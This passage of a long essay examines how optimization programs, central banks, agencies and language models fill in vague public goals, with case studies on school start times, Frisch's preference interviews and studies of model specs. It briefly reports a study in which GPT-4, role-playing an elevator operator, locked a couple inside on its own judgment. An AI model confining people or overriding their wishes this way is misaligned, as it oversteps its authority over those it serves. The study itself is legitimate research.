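In 2019, California passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00, beginning in July 2022. San Francisco's schools had 18 or 19 different start times, many of which broke the new rules. In December 2020, the district's chief of operations asked Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston plan, for help.

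Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, that one lesson from Boston was that a good schedule matters less than letting people who know the schools explore what is possible and what they want. With Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin he used **interactive optimization**, in which people look at what a program has found, change their instructions and look again. It worked like this:

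1. The researchers used a much simpler estimate of bus costs than in Boston. The program could then produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of about 30 minutes.
2. They narrowed more than a septillion possible timetables down to a few thousand that would not ruin the bus budget.
3. District officials opened a Google spreadsheet, ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted, and saw the best timetables that remained.
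4. If they disliked what they saw, they changed the boxes.

The third and fourth steps distinguish San Francisco's process from Boston's. In Boston, the researchers looked for the best timetable under a set of weights. In San Francisco, they looked for timetables that were good enough on cost, and officials compared these to find out what else they cared about. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal that published the study, calls this "objective discovery". Dewey similarly argued that people work out their ends while considering the means. Researchers who helped the same district redraw its school zones ran into a similar problem. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer report in *Optimization Meets Participation* that people often struggle to give their preferences before they have seen workable zones.

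By April 2021 the district had a timetable in which every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Delarue, Lian and Martin (2025) say in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that this was the first time an American district had used optimization to change its start times. They say that the change covered all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year. The district expected to save only about $3 million when it announced the change, and its breakdown adds up to only 127 schools (SFUSD, 2021). Of these, 48 kept their old times and 15 moved by an hour or more. Three more schools joined the new system a year later (SFUSD, 2022). The district made the change during an emergency, but kept it afterward, and the three start times still appear in SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26*.

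It is less clear that families liked it. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that most of the nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff surveyed approved, though the study itself puts the number surveyed at about 27,000. But Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), an undergraduate project on the survey, analyzes only 6,304 responses and finds that response rates ranged from under 10 percent to almost 50 percent across schools. The larger figures may be the number of people the researchers invited. Average satisfaction in Patel's data is 3.26 out of 5, slightly above neutral.

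That average hides big differences:

| Start time the family got | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Families seem to have been judging their own start time more than the method that produced it. Black respondents averaged 2.98 and Asian respondents 3.41. The survey also covered only elementary and K-8 schools, so it left out the high-school families the law was mainly meant to help.

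San Francisco is also not a good example of citizens choosing the ends. Delarue and colleagues describe policymakers exploring the timetables. A later paper by Martin and two other researchers lists parents and principals among the people who used the tools, but the district did not survey families in general until spring 2022, after they had lived with the new times for most of a year. San Francisco tested whether officials can work out their own goals by looking at options, and it appears that they can.

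### Comparing the two cities

Boston computed one answer and San Francisco let people explore, but that difference may not explain why Boston failed and San Francisco succeeded, because the cities also differed in many other ways.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools keeping their old time | 16% | 38% |
| Schools moving an hour or more | About half | 12% |
| Notice given to families | Nine months | Twelve weeks |
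| State law requiring later starts | No | Yes |
| Were families using the old times? | Yes | Not for over a year |

The last row may matter most. Covid-19 had already disrupted everyone's routine, and Delarue called it a chance to start with a clean slate. After a year at home with their children, parents had less of an existing schedule to defend. San Francisco's plan also changed less. The method may explain this, if officials used the tools to avoid large moves, or the old timetable may have been closer to what the law and the buses required.

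The law supports the ends–means reply in one respect. Elected legislators set an important end in advance, as a numerical limit, and the timetable kept to it. But they didn't decide which elementary schools would open at 7:50 so that the bus schedule could meet the limit.

Boston shows that people can agree on a list of goals, get a plan that serves those goals very well, and still reject it for reasons the list left out. San Francisco shows that officials can explore the options and settle on a timetable that lasts. Neither case shows how often either result would occur elsewhere. San Francisco is also not much of an independent test, because the researchers chose its method in response to what went wrong in Boston and then evaluated it themselves.

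A better test would change only the method. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) reports such a test in a simulation of ten San Francisco schools, each assigned one of three start times, which gives 59,049 possible timetables. One AI system played a principal, a parent or an official, and another used optimization software to propose timetables. Each simulated person had a hidden formula that scored every timetable, but she described her wishes in ordinary language, as a real principal would. The proposed timetable was the best by her formula 17 percent of the time when she tried to explain everything at the start and got a single answer, and 65 percent of the time when the two systems could go back and forth.

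This result is awkward for the ends–means reply even if Dewey was wrong. The simulated principals had complete and fixed preferences from the start, as the reply requires of voters, yet stating those preferences once usually failed to produce the right timetable. Real principals might do worse because they may not know what they want, or better because they know things about their schools that nobody wrote into a formula.

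But each of these conversations served one person. Parents at a single Boston elementary school could not agree on a start time. A system that found every parent's favorite timetable would have left the district with thousands of timetables, which its one fleet of buses could not all follow.

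## Central banks, planning and the choice of instruments under a fixed target

Everyone in a country shares one interest rate, much as Boston's families shared one fleet of buses. For decades, politicians have given central banks goals such as stable prices, and sometimes high employment, and unelected economists have decided how to set the rate to meet them. If voters can control policy by fixing its targets, we should see evidence of that in central banking.

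### Tinbergen's rule

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who became the first director of his country's Central Planning Bureau in 1945, described designing economic policy as a problem in which the aims are given and the means are the unknowns. The aims are targets, which are numbers the government wants to reach, such as a rate of unemployment. The means are instruments, which are numbers it controls, such as a tax rate. Tinbergen's rule, from a 1952 book, is that a government can generally hit any fixed set of targets at once if it has as many independent instruments as targets.

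Imagine a country where inflation and unemployment are both 4 percent. Parliament wants inflation of 2 percent and unemployment of 4 percent. The central bank can tighten policy by an amount r, which lowers inflation and raises unemployment. The government can also spend an amount s on hiring subsidies, which create jobs but push prices up a little:

inflation = 4 − r + 0.5s

unemployment = 4 + r − s

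Setting r and s both to 4 gives inflation of 2 and unemployment of 4, as parliament asked. Because both targets can be met, nobody has to decide how many jobs a point of inflation is worth. A machine could do this algebra without making a value judgment, so the ends–means reply is right in this case.

The two instruments have to be independent. If the second were selling government bonds, and this moved inflation and unemployment in the same proportions as r does, the country would in effect have only one instrument.

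Tinbergen's rule is only about reaching numerical targets, but as Myrdal pointed out, people also value means for their own sake. The hiring subsidies need funding, so if voters also want taxes to stay where they are, the country has three targets and two instruments. If parliament instead caps the subsidies at 2, bringing inflation down to 2 percent would leave unemployment at 5 percent. Each objection to an instrument either adds a target or restricts an instrument, which complicates Tinbergen's count of targets and instruments.

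A government with more instruments than targets also has choices to make. Tinbergen distinguished contradictory policies from indeterminate ones, where the government has to specify its target more exactly. With a third instrument, the country could hit both targets in many different ways, some better for pensioners and others better for builders. This indeterminacy is harmless only if nobody minds which way the government chooses.

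### One interest rate and two targets

A central bank acting alone mostly has one instrument. Without the subsidies, tightening by r gives inflation of 4 − r and unemployment of 4 + r. The bank can hit the inflation target with r = 2 or the unemployment target with r = 0, but not both.

Economists usually handle this by squaring the distance from each target, so that large misses count for much more than small ones, and adding up the results. The bank then chooses r to minimize

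(2 − r)² + λr²

where λ is the weight on missing the unemployment target compared with missing the inflation target. The answer is r = 2/(1 + λ).

| Weight on unemployment (λ) | Tightening (r) | Inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Parliament voted for both targets, and all three rows are consistent with that vote. In a country with 30 million workers, moving from the second row to the third would keep 150,000 more people in work but make prices rise half a percentage point faster for everyone.

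The result also depends on squaring the distances, which leads the bank to compromise. If it adds up the plain distances instead, it tightens by the full 2 points when λ is below 1 and not at all when λ is above 1.

### Frisch asks the politicians

Perhaps somebody should ask parliament for λ. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics with Tinbergen, spent years trying to do something like this. Mises Wire's *Ragnar Frisch*, which is hostile to economic planning, quotes the sample question from his Nobel lecture, *From Utopian Theory to Practical Applications* (1970). Would a politician rather have 3 percent unemployment with 5 percent inflation, or 10 percent unemployment with 1 percent inflation?

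Frisch explained the technique in a later talk, which the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings recorded. The interviewer offers a politician two packages and keeps adjusting one number in one of them, halving the remaining range each time, until the politician cannot choose. People take longer to answer as they near that point, so the interviewer can use a stopwatch to guess where it lies.

Suppose a minister prefers a package of 4 percent unemployment and 4 percent inflation to one of 6 percent unemployment and 2 percent inflation. The interviewer then raises unemployment in the first package to 5 percent, and she can't decide between the two. They are equally bad under the formula above only if λ is 4/3, so her answers reveal the weight she puts on unemployment even though she has never heard of λ. With that weight, the bank should tighten by about 0.86.

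The method is also quick. If the interviewer knows how someone weighs unemployment against growth, and growth against inflation, he can work out how she weighs unemployment against inflation. Under Frisch's assumptions, he needs only four series of questions to cover five aims.

In October 1970 Frisch tried the method on a senior civil servant in Norway's finance ministry. The official listed 17 things that mattered, and they used the first five: unemployment, growth, regional inequality, consumer prices and the trade balance. The official's answers were reasonably consistent. The ratio of the weights for unemployment and regional inequality was 0.675 when Frisch compared the two directly, and about 0.72 when he calculated it through growth.

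One startling result, though, was that the official seemed willing to give up a whole percentage point of annual growth to improve the trade balance by just 123 million kroner. Frisch concluded that the packages had involved such a large trade deficit that a "red lamp" had come on in the man's mind. Frisch had assumed that each weight stays constant, which he knew was unrealistic over such wide ranges. A planner who used that weight in a year with a small deficit would have sacrificed a lot of growth for very little benefit.

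Frisch told the people he interviewed to treat the packages as gifts from Santa Claus and to forget about the policies that would produce them. This makes the answers easier to use, but it leaves out any value people place on the means. A minister who would accept 5 percent inflation, but not a wage freeze to keep it there, has no way to tell the interviewer so.

Politicians also disagree with each other. In a discussion published with *Selection and implementation the econometrics of the future* (1965), Frisch said he had found that a minister of agriculture had different preferences from a minister of education or industry. He wanted parliament to spend most of its time negotiating one numerical statement of its preferences, and he called the usual practice of voting on one measure after another "prehistoric". He also expected politicians to dislike the computer's first plan. The expert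 would then revise the weights and try again until they were satisfied. San Francisco's officials did much the same with their spreadsheet fifty years later.

Accounts differ on how well the interviews went. Frisch said he got meaningful results from leading politicians, including India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Bhagwati (2018), in *Jagdish Bhagwati on The Errors and Fallacies of Theoretical Planning*, remembers hearing that Frisch pestered Nehru about how much income he would sacrifice for how much employment, until Nehru said goodbye and told an aide never to bring him back. Bhagwati worked for the aide, but he tells it as a funny story about planners, so it may have been exaggerated in the retelling.

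The Norwegian evidence is better. Bjerve (1995), in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway*, reports that Frisch's work on preferences remained academic and that the country's planners did not adopt his interviewing techniques. They did adopt economic models, including one called MODIS, which helped to calculate the national budget for 1961 and was followed by larger versions. So Norway's government used computers to work out the effects of its policies, but never gave one a formula for its goals.

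Bjerve, who admired Frisch, thinks he was far too ambitious. Politicians may also have had their own reasons for not cooperating. A minister who publishes her λ reveals exactly how much extra unemployment she would accept to lower inflation by one point, and her opponents will quote it at the next election.

### Who chooses the goal?

Modern central banks operate without a published λ. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), distinguish two kinds of independence. A bank with goal independence sets the ultimate goals of monetary policy, and might decide that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence decides only how to pursue its goals. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government specified its goals. This arrangement closely resembles the ends–means reply and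 Christiano's division of work between citizens and experts.

Debelle and Fischer prefer the New Zealand kind of arrangement. They argue that countries face a real tradeoff between the depth of recessions and the stability of inflation, and that a bank isolated from political pressure should not decide how to make it. But it is hard to take this decision away from the bank, because banks with the same target can pursue it at different speeds. When inflation was rising in 1991, Germany's Bundesbank could have raised short-term interest rates to, say, 15 percent, which would have prevented some of the inflation but reduced output more. It chose to move more slowly.

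The Bank of England shows how much room this leaves. Since 1997 the government has set the Bank's inflation target, now 2 percent, and a committee of nine has set interest rates. By law, the Bank must put price stability first and, subject to that, support the government's policies for growth and employment. Read literally, this ranking makes λ zero, so in the example the Bank would tighten by 2 and accept unemployment of 6 percent.

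The committee's remit makes allowance for shocks that push inflation off target, since forcing it back too quickly could do needless damage. The committee therefore has to choose a speed. Suppose it can return inflation to 2 percent within a year by raising unemployment by 2 points for that year, or within four years by raising unemployment by half a point throughout. A committee that cares more about avoiding a sharp recession will take the slower path, so choosing the speed is largely equivalent to choosing λ in the formula.

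In August 2025 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee needed two votes to set the interest rate. At first four members wanted no change, four wanted a quarter-point cut, and one wanted a half-point cut. That last member then accepted a quarter point, which gave the smaller cut a majority of five to four. All nine had the same target and the same staff forecasts. Some of their disagreement was surely factual, about how the economy would behave, but the target could not have resolved the rest.

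Elected politicians can at least correct the Bank's instructions easily. The Treasury restates the target and the government's economic policy every year, and can change either. (The public plays no direct part in this, so it is only a distant relative of the amended reply.)

The European Central Bank (ECB) has instructions that are much vaguer and much harder to change. The European Union's treaties make price stability its primary objective but do not define it numerically. The ECB itself defined it as inflation below 2 percent in 1998, and has aimed for exactly 2 percent since 2021. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, it has some goal independence as well as instrument independence. It must also support the EU's general economic policies, if this does not endanger price stability, to help achieve aims that include balanced growth, full employment, social progress and environmental protection.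 The treaties do not rank these aims, and every member state must agree to any treaty amendment.

Jens van 't Klooster and Nik de Boer argue in *What to Do with the ECB's Secondary Mandate* (2023) that the ECB must take its secondary aims seriously but lacks the democratic standing to choose among them alone. In 2022, for instance, the ECB began to favor companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds. Protecting the environment is one of those aims, but so is full employment. If favoring companies in regions with high unemployment would have served price stability equally well, the treaties don't specify which companies the ECB should have favored.

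One proposal is for the EU's political institutions to give the ECB guidance on its secondary aims. Politicians who start by advising on the environment may go on to demand lower interest rates. That risk is real, but general guidance given in public is quite different from a private call about next month's rate. Without guidance, the ECB still has to choose, and even buying bonds in proportion to the market favors the companies that borrow most.

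### Giving the bank different weights on purpose

Voters never supply a weight. Debelle and Fischer discuss the possibility that even a bank with exactly the voters' weights would serve those voters badly.

Workers know that a central bank that cares a lot about jobs will be tempted to create some by letting prices rise faster than expected, so they ask for higher wages in advance. Inflation ends up higher, with no extra jobs. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Workers then expect low inflation and ask for smaller wage increases.

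In Debelle and Fischer's model, average inflation falls to zero if the central bank gives no weight to output. But that bank would do too little to soften recessions, so the best weight lies between zero and the public's own. They conclude that a country does better by choosing a bank with that weight than by choosing one that shares the public's preferences.

A defender of the ends–means reply can fairly answer that the voters' ends have not changed and that a banker who hates inflation is just a means to them. But the public then loses an easy way to check on the bank. The bank is supposed to care less about unemployment than voters do, so evidence that it does cannot show that it has strayed from its job.

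The evidence is roughly what the theory would lead one to expect, with one surprise. Among industrialized countries up to the early 1990s, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and did not grow more slowly. Debelle and Fischer warn that this may be partly because countries that hate inflation are more likely both to keep it low and to create independent banks. The surprise was in the recessions. One might expect a bank with a fierce reputation to bring inflation down cheaply, since people would believe its threats, but countries with more independent banks tended to lose more output:

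| | Output lost (% of GDP) | Fall in inflation (points) | Output lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980–84 | 16.2 | 8.83 | 1.83 |
| Germany, 1981–86 | 21.2 | 5.95 | 3.56 |

Germans may have thought this was worth accepting, given how much many of them feared inflation. But Debelle and Fischer take it as a sign that a central bank can be too independent. This view was unfashionable in 1994. Debelle recalled at a Bank of England conference in 2017, in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, that independence was "all the rage" that year.

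### Could a tax authority work the same way?

The economist Alan Blinder drew a bolder conclusion from central banks' success. He had worked in the White House and then as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. At the White House, discussions of a policy's merits soon turned to its message and its enemies in Congress, while at the Fed people argued about the merits. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Blinder asks why only monetary policy should be handled this way.

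The usual reasons for an independent central bank are that its work is technical, that its decisions take years to have their full effect, and that the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit. Blinder points out that the same reasons apply to taxes. He sketches an independent tax authority, without quite recommending it. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to encourage things like saving and home ownership, and how to share the burden between rich and poor. The authority would fill in the details and explain its reasoning in public. Politicians would appoint its leaders, could remove them for good cause, and could take back its powers.

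Blinder thinks his scheme might make politics more democratic, because Congress now answers the big questions only implicitly, through an inconsistent set of tax breaks. Under the scheme, legislators would have to say what they wanted. The ends–means reply has the same advantage.

He is also frank about its limits. He writes that members of the Fed's rate-setting committee who agree on every technical question can still reach different conclusions if they "attach different moral weights to unemployment and inflation". Congress gave the Fed both goals but no weights, so this former vice chairman is describing the λ problem from experience.

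The problem is worse for taxes. Blinder considers a cut in capital gains tax that would encourage investment but favor the wealthy, and says that legislators should decide whether to make it. But many details of the tax code raise the same issue. A rule about when a farm counts as a business, for example, will help some farmers and cost other taxpayers money. An authority would have little left to do if it referred every such question back to Congress, but it would be deciding who gains and who loses if it answered them itself. Blinder acknowledges that the case for experts is strongest where policies pick out particular winners, because interest groups do the most damage there, but that the case for leaving the decision to elected politicians is strongest there too. He suggests that voters might say which kinds of policy they want used for redistribution and leave the others to experts,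 then admits that this sounds "altogether too rational".

Interest rates also create winners and losers. A rise helps savers and hurts people with large mortgages. A rate change is easier to treat as a technical matter partly because it applies to everyone at once and doesn't single out individuals.

### The fight over the Federal Reserve

These arguments took on much more practical importance in 2025, when President Trump repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. In August he tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. She sued, and the Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026. That month, Fed chair Jerome Powell said the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates. Trump said he knew nothing about it.

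Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also made a more principled complaint in 2025. He argued that the Fed had endangered its independence by straying beyond its mandate, and that its enormous bond purchases had favored people who already owned assets. His politics are very different from van 't Klooster and de Boer's, but he too objected that a central bank had made distributive choices it wasn't elected to make.

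A government can accept that complaint without accepting the president's methods. Trump was trying to control the instrument while leaving the legal goals unchanged. If he thought the Fed gave too little weight to employment, he could have asked Congress to require it to give more. That would have been slower, but everyone could have seen and debated the change. Dismissing a governor does not specify how much weight her successor should give unemployment, except perhaps by signalling the president's current preference.

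The record supports the claim by defenders of delegation that elected bodies can set goals, leave the instruments to experts for decades, and keep the power to change the arrangement. Countries that did this have mostly had lower inflation, and handing interest rates back to politicians before an election would probably make things worse. But the critics are right that setting goals doesn't settle every political choice. Unless a government has enough instruments to hit every target, somebody still has to choose between a little more inflation and a little more unemployment, and in practice central bankers have made that choice.

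Legislators could take back more control over how quickly inflation returns to target without setting interest rates themselves. A central bank could publish a fast path and a slow path, with forecast unemployment for each, and parliament could say in advance which kind it prefers. If parliament chose before every interest rate decision, it would again be tempted to create jobs with surprise inflation, but it could choose every few years instead. Canada's government and central bank already renew their agreement on the inflation target every five years, and they could agree on the speed at the same time.

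## Whether human officials do the same, and what changes with a machine

Like central bankers, officials who apply a law containing words such as "safe" or "reasonable" have to decide what counts. Defenders of AI rule can therefore argue that the depoliticization charge would apply equally to government by human officials. If the city hired a traffic engineer instead of using an AI system, and she read "without hurting poorer commuters" as a limit of two extra minutes, she would be making the same value choice as the machine. Few people would say that the city had abolished politics by hiring her.

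This defense answers anyone who thinks unelected people may never make value choices, since no modern government could meet that standard. But it matters why residents accept the engineer's value choices. If they can find out what she decided, complain to her and get the council to overrule her, they have no reason to accept a machine until they can do the same with it. If they accept her choices only because they never noticed she was making them, the comparison gives them a reason to complain about both.

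In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point out that human administration has well-documented errors and biases, and recommend asking whether an AI tool is likely to do better than the status quo. This is the right test for questions with checkable answers, such as which restaurants have rats. It helps less in deciding how many minutes a life is worth, because people who disagree about that also disagree about what counts as better.

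### How officials can fill gaps legitimately

The philosopher Henry Richardson's *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) is about when citizens should accept such choices. He argues that legislatures usually leave the ends in a statute vague, so officials have to make them more specific while looking for the best means. He sees a danger of bureaucratic domination, since an agency that settles what a law is for can impose its own aims on everyone else. He doesn't think cost-benefit analysis removes this danger, because it takes the ends as given when officials have to reason about them.

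His solution is to make the officials' work part of the public's reasoning about what to do. American agencies already do a rough version of this. An agency that wants to issue a regulation normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, responds to the important ones and explains its final choice. A court can strike down the regulation if the explanation is poor.

Richardson hopes that such procedures will produce what he calls deep compromises, in which people revise their aims partly out of concern for each other. In a bare compromise, people accept a different policy but keep their original aims. Suppose the city's engineer proposes a limit of three extra minutes, and a night cleaner comments that three minutes would make her miss the last connecting bus and delay her by an hour. A father who had campaigned for the safest possible roads reads this and now wants the safest roads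 that keep the bus connections. The engineer changes the proposed limit from extra minutes to missed connections.

Real agencies often fall well short of Richardson's ideal. Trade associations pay people to write comments, while night cleaners are asleep during office hours. Officials also make many choices without publishing a draft. Comparing the ideal official with an ordinary machine would therefore be unfair.

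His procedure doesn't require a human to write the draft, either. A city could publish an AI system's specification and take comments for two months. If 10,000 arrived, the system could answer all of them, while an office of five people would skim most. But the comments must also be able to change the result, and someone whom residents can hold responsible must decide whether they should.

### What American law requires

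Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites a 2020 survey in which 45 percent of 142 US federal agencies had already experimented with machine learning. How much agencies may leave to machine learning depends partly on the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress cannot give away its power to make laws. In practice, Congress gives agencies a great deal of power, because since 1928 the Supreme Court has required only that a statute contain an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. 1935 is the only year in which the Court has struck down statutes for lacking one. In June 2025, the Court kept the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* and voted six to three to uphold a phone and internet service fund whose size a regulator determines.

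Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that machine learning can fit within this doctrine because someone at the agency has to write the algorithm's objective as a formula, which is much more definite than most statutes. Their shorter version in The Regulatory Review, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, adds that the basic terms of the objective will always be open to disclosure, even if other details are exempt. Coglianese's *Administrative Law in the Automated State* suggests that algorithms might even be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than human officials, since a program will not, for example, bend a rule to please a future employer.

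The legal argument seems sound, but it does not show that citizens choose the ends. Suppose Congress tells an agency to make roads "reasonably safe", and an official writes "deaths avoided − 2 × minutes" into a program. The agency would probably pass the test, although neither Congress nor any voter chose the weight of 2. Coglianese and Lehr give defenders a good answer to the fear that machines will pick our goals, but the ends–means reply also requires that citizens, rather than officials, pick them.

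Judges now watch some of these gaps more closely than they used to. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court required courts to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reading. But the Court accepted that Congress can deliberately give agencies discretion, with words like "reasonable". A judge can then check that the agency stayed within its limits and explained itself, but won't make the agency's choice for it.

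The legal scholar Bell is less optimistic about AI in agencies. Under the norms of administrative law, an agency should judge people individually by announced criteria, connect its regulations rationally to some purpose, and let outsiders review its decisions. Bell thinks AI has adverse implications for all these norms, and that the tension will, for now, limit agencies' most ambitious uses of it. Publishing the objective helps an agency meet the norm of announced criteria, but a resident could know how the formula values her time and still not know why a model forecasts six extra minutes on her street.

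### Does a formula make politics more visible?

The economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller are more hopeful about the need for a written objective. In *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* (2020), they argue that machine learning will force governments to be more explicit about what they want, because somebody has to specify what the system should optimize. Officials would have to state tradeoffs they used to leave vague, and the public might have to debate how much weight each goal gets. AI would then make politics more visible, the opposite of what the depoliticization charge predicts.

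Human officials make these trade-offs too. A traffic engineer may never say what a minute is worth, even to herself. Over twenty years she could approve one junction that makes sense only if a minute is worth at least three avoided deaths, and reject another that would make sense if a minute were worth even half of one, without anyone noticing the inconsistency. A program with a single weight can't be inconsistent in this way, because it values a minute the same at every junction.

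But the public may never see the weight. Boston's program had weights, but parents saw only a timetable. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Procurement as Policy*, point out that governments buy their machine-learning systems, which leaves agencies and the public with little input into the design or even knowledge of it. A contractor may be the only person who has seen the tradeoff. Coyle and Weller themselves think technical explanations will often work only when the organization using the system is trustworthy and accountable.

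Visibility also has a drawback if Sunstein is right that vagueness helps opponents live with the same law. But OpenAI found precision helpful in writing the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's staff could often reach real consensus, especially when they wrote down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. People in general may disagree less than they suppose, but OpenAI's staff all chose to work for the same company, and an employee who hates the outcome can quit more easily than a resident can leave a city.

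Human officials can also start work under a vague mandate, which an optimizer can't do. The engineer can settle what the mandate means one junction at a time, so each dispute stays small and the council can step in before the next junction.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Language models change this argument, because nobody has to give them a formula. A city official could paste in the nine words from the ballot, attach the table of plans and ask for a recommendation. The model would give one, probably with a sensible paragraph about balance, and nobody would have written down how many deaths a minute is worth. The company that trained the model did use a mathematical objective, but it was about which answers to reward and had nothing to do with roads. Coglianese and Lehr's assurance and Coyle and Weller's hope both weaken here, since they rely on somebody having to state the goal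 exactly. (The official could ask the model to draft a formula and then publish it, but she doesn't have to.)

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm and otherwise require it to obey them. A deadly virus had put the city in lockdown, and a couple who were apparently unaware of this wanted to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the elevator. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them any longer risked doing more harm than good. Nobody had told the model how long a given risk of infection would justify confining them.

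Two 2025 studies measured how much room written rules leave for this kind of judgment. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, went looking for conflicts between values:

1. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Language models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. After filtering, more than 300,000 requests remained.
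3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and an AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value.
4. For a sample of requests, three AI judges read OpenAI's Model Spec and decided whether the answers of OpenAI's own models complied with it.

At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The comparison among OpenAI's five models is more informative, because the company trained them all to follow the same document, the Spec. The judges found that all five had broken the Spec, or might have, on 1.1 percent of a random sample of requests and on 5.1 percent of the requests where the five disagreed widely. If very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may conflict. One request was about charging different prices in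 richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and both violated the rule about taking an objective point of view, though it is hard to imagine what an objective answer would have been.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Pairs of judges agreed about 72 percent of the time. They flagged about 40 percent of answers as problematic on average, so they would have agreed about 52 percent of the time by chance. The actual rate was roughly 42 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting curriculum because nothing in it was false, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories was not factual.

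Zhang and colleagues built these requests to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use, and newer models may behave differently. Still, in the study, Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok tended to favor efficiency. So a city that chooses its supplier on price may also be choosing some of its values.

He and colleagues tested whether models agree about what a single rule requires. They adapted 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, and had five openly available models judge whether answers in real conversations obeyed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85 percent for two rules, one about recognizing a right to equality and fair treatment and the other about wanting only humanity's benefit.

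This sounds worse than it is, because if five judges each depart independently from the usual reading only 13 percent of the time, at least one will do so in about half of all cases (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Five human officials might do no better. Still, a resident whose case went to the dissenting model would get a different answer under the same rule.

The researchers then had a model rewrite the most contested rules until twelve ways of reading them, some literal and some based on the rule's purpose, mostly led to the same verdict. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all readings agree, to 1, when they split evenly. A rule requiring answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty scored 0.265. The rewritten rule, which prohibited answers that "promote or condone" them, scored 0.027.

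Most of the seven people who checked the new wording saw no substantial change in its meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge one. A neutral account of how the slave trade was financed passes the new rule and might fail the old one, so the rule became clearer partly because it was weakened. An agency that weakened a regulation this way would normally have to publish the change and defend it, and opponents could sue. He and colleagues argue that the companies training AI systems have no comparable safeguards.

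### OpenAI's five values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the old style rules.

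Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the updated document similar in philosophy to the previous one and notes that its five values often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. Those cases are the ones that matter for government, because an easy choice such as plan E doesn't require a rule.

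In March, OpenAI explained why good judgment isn't enough. The company wrote that intelligence doesn't determine which tradeoffs a model should make between values, and that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people couldn't debate where the limits should be. The October version doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI still publishes detailed rules.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec describes a dilemma much like the one facing the city. A model that follows only the letter of its instructions fails people in cases they didn't anticipate. But a model that privately decides what they "really" want, or what society should choose, replaces their judgment with its own. Under the Spec, the model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as her decision. This is close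 to the amended reply, but it applies to one person at a time.

When a city uses the model, the user is whichever official is typing. The Spec ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, developers or users, so residents have no place in the ranking. If it is unclear what "without hurting poorer commuters" means, the official can clarify it, but the answer will reflect the official's view. The value of minimizing harm should give residents some protection, but a model is unlikely to refuse to help with a plan that adds six minutes to a bus ride. The city would have to require consultation with residents in its own instructions.

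### Officials and machines compared

| | Human official | Program with a written objective | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Yes, but they may not be the real ones | Shows its weights, but may not explain its forecasts | Yes, but they may not be the real ones |
| Appeal | To a superior, a tribunal or a court | To whoever controls the objective | To whoever can overrule it |
| Uniformity | Varies from one official to another | The same formula for everyone | Varies with the model and the wording |
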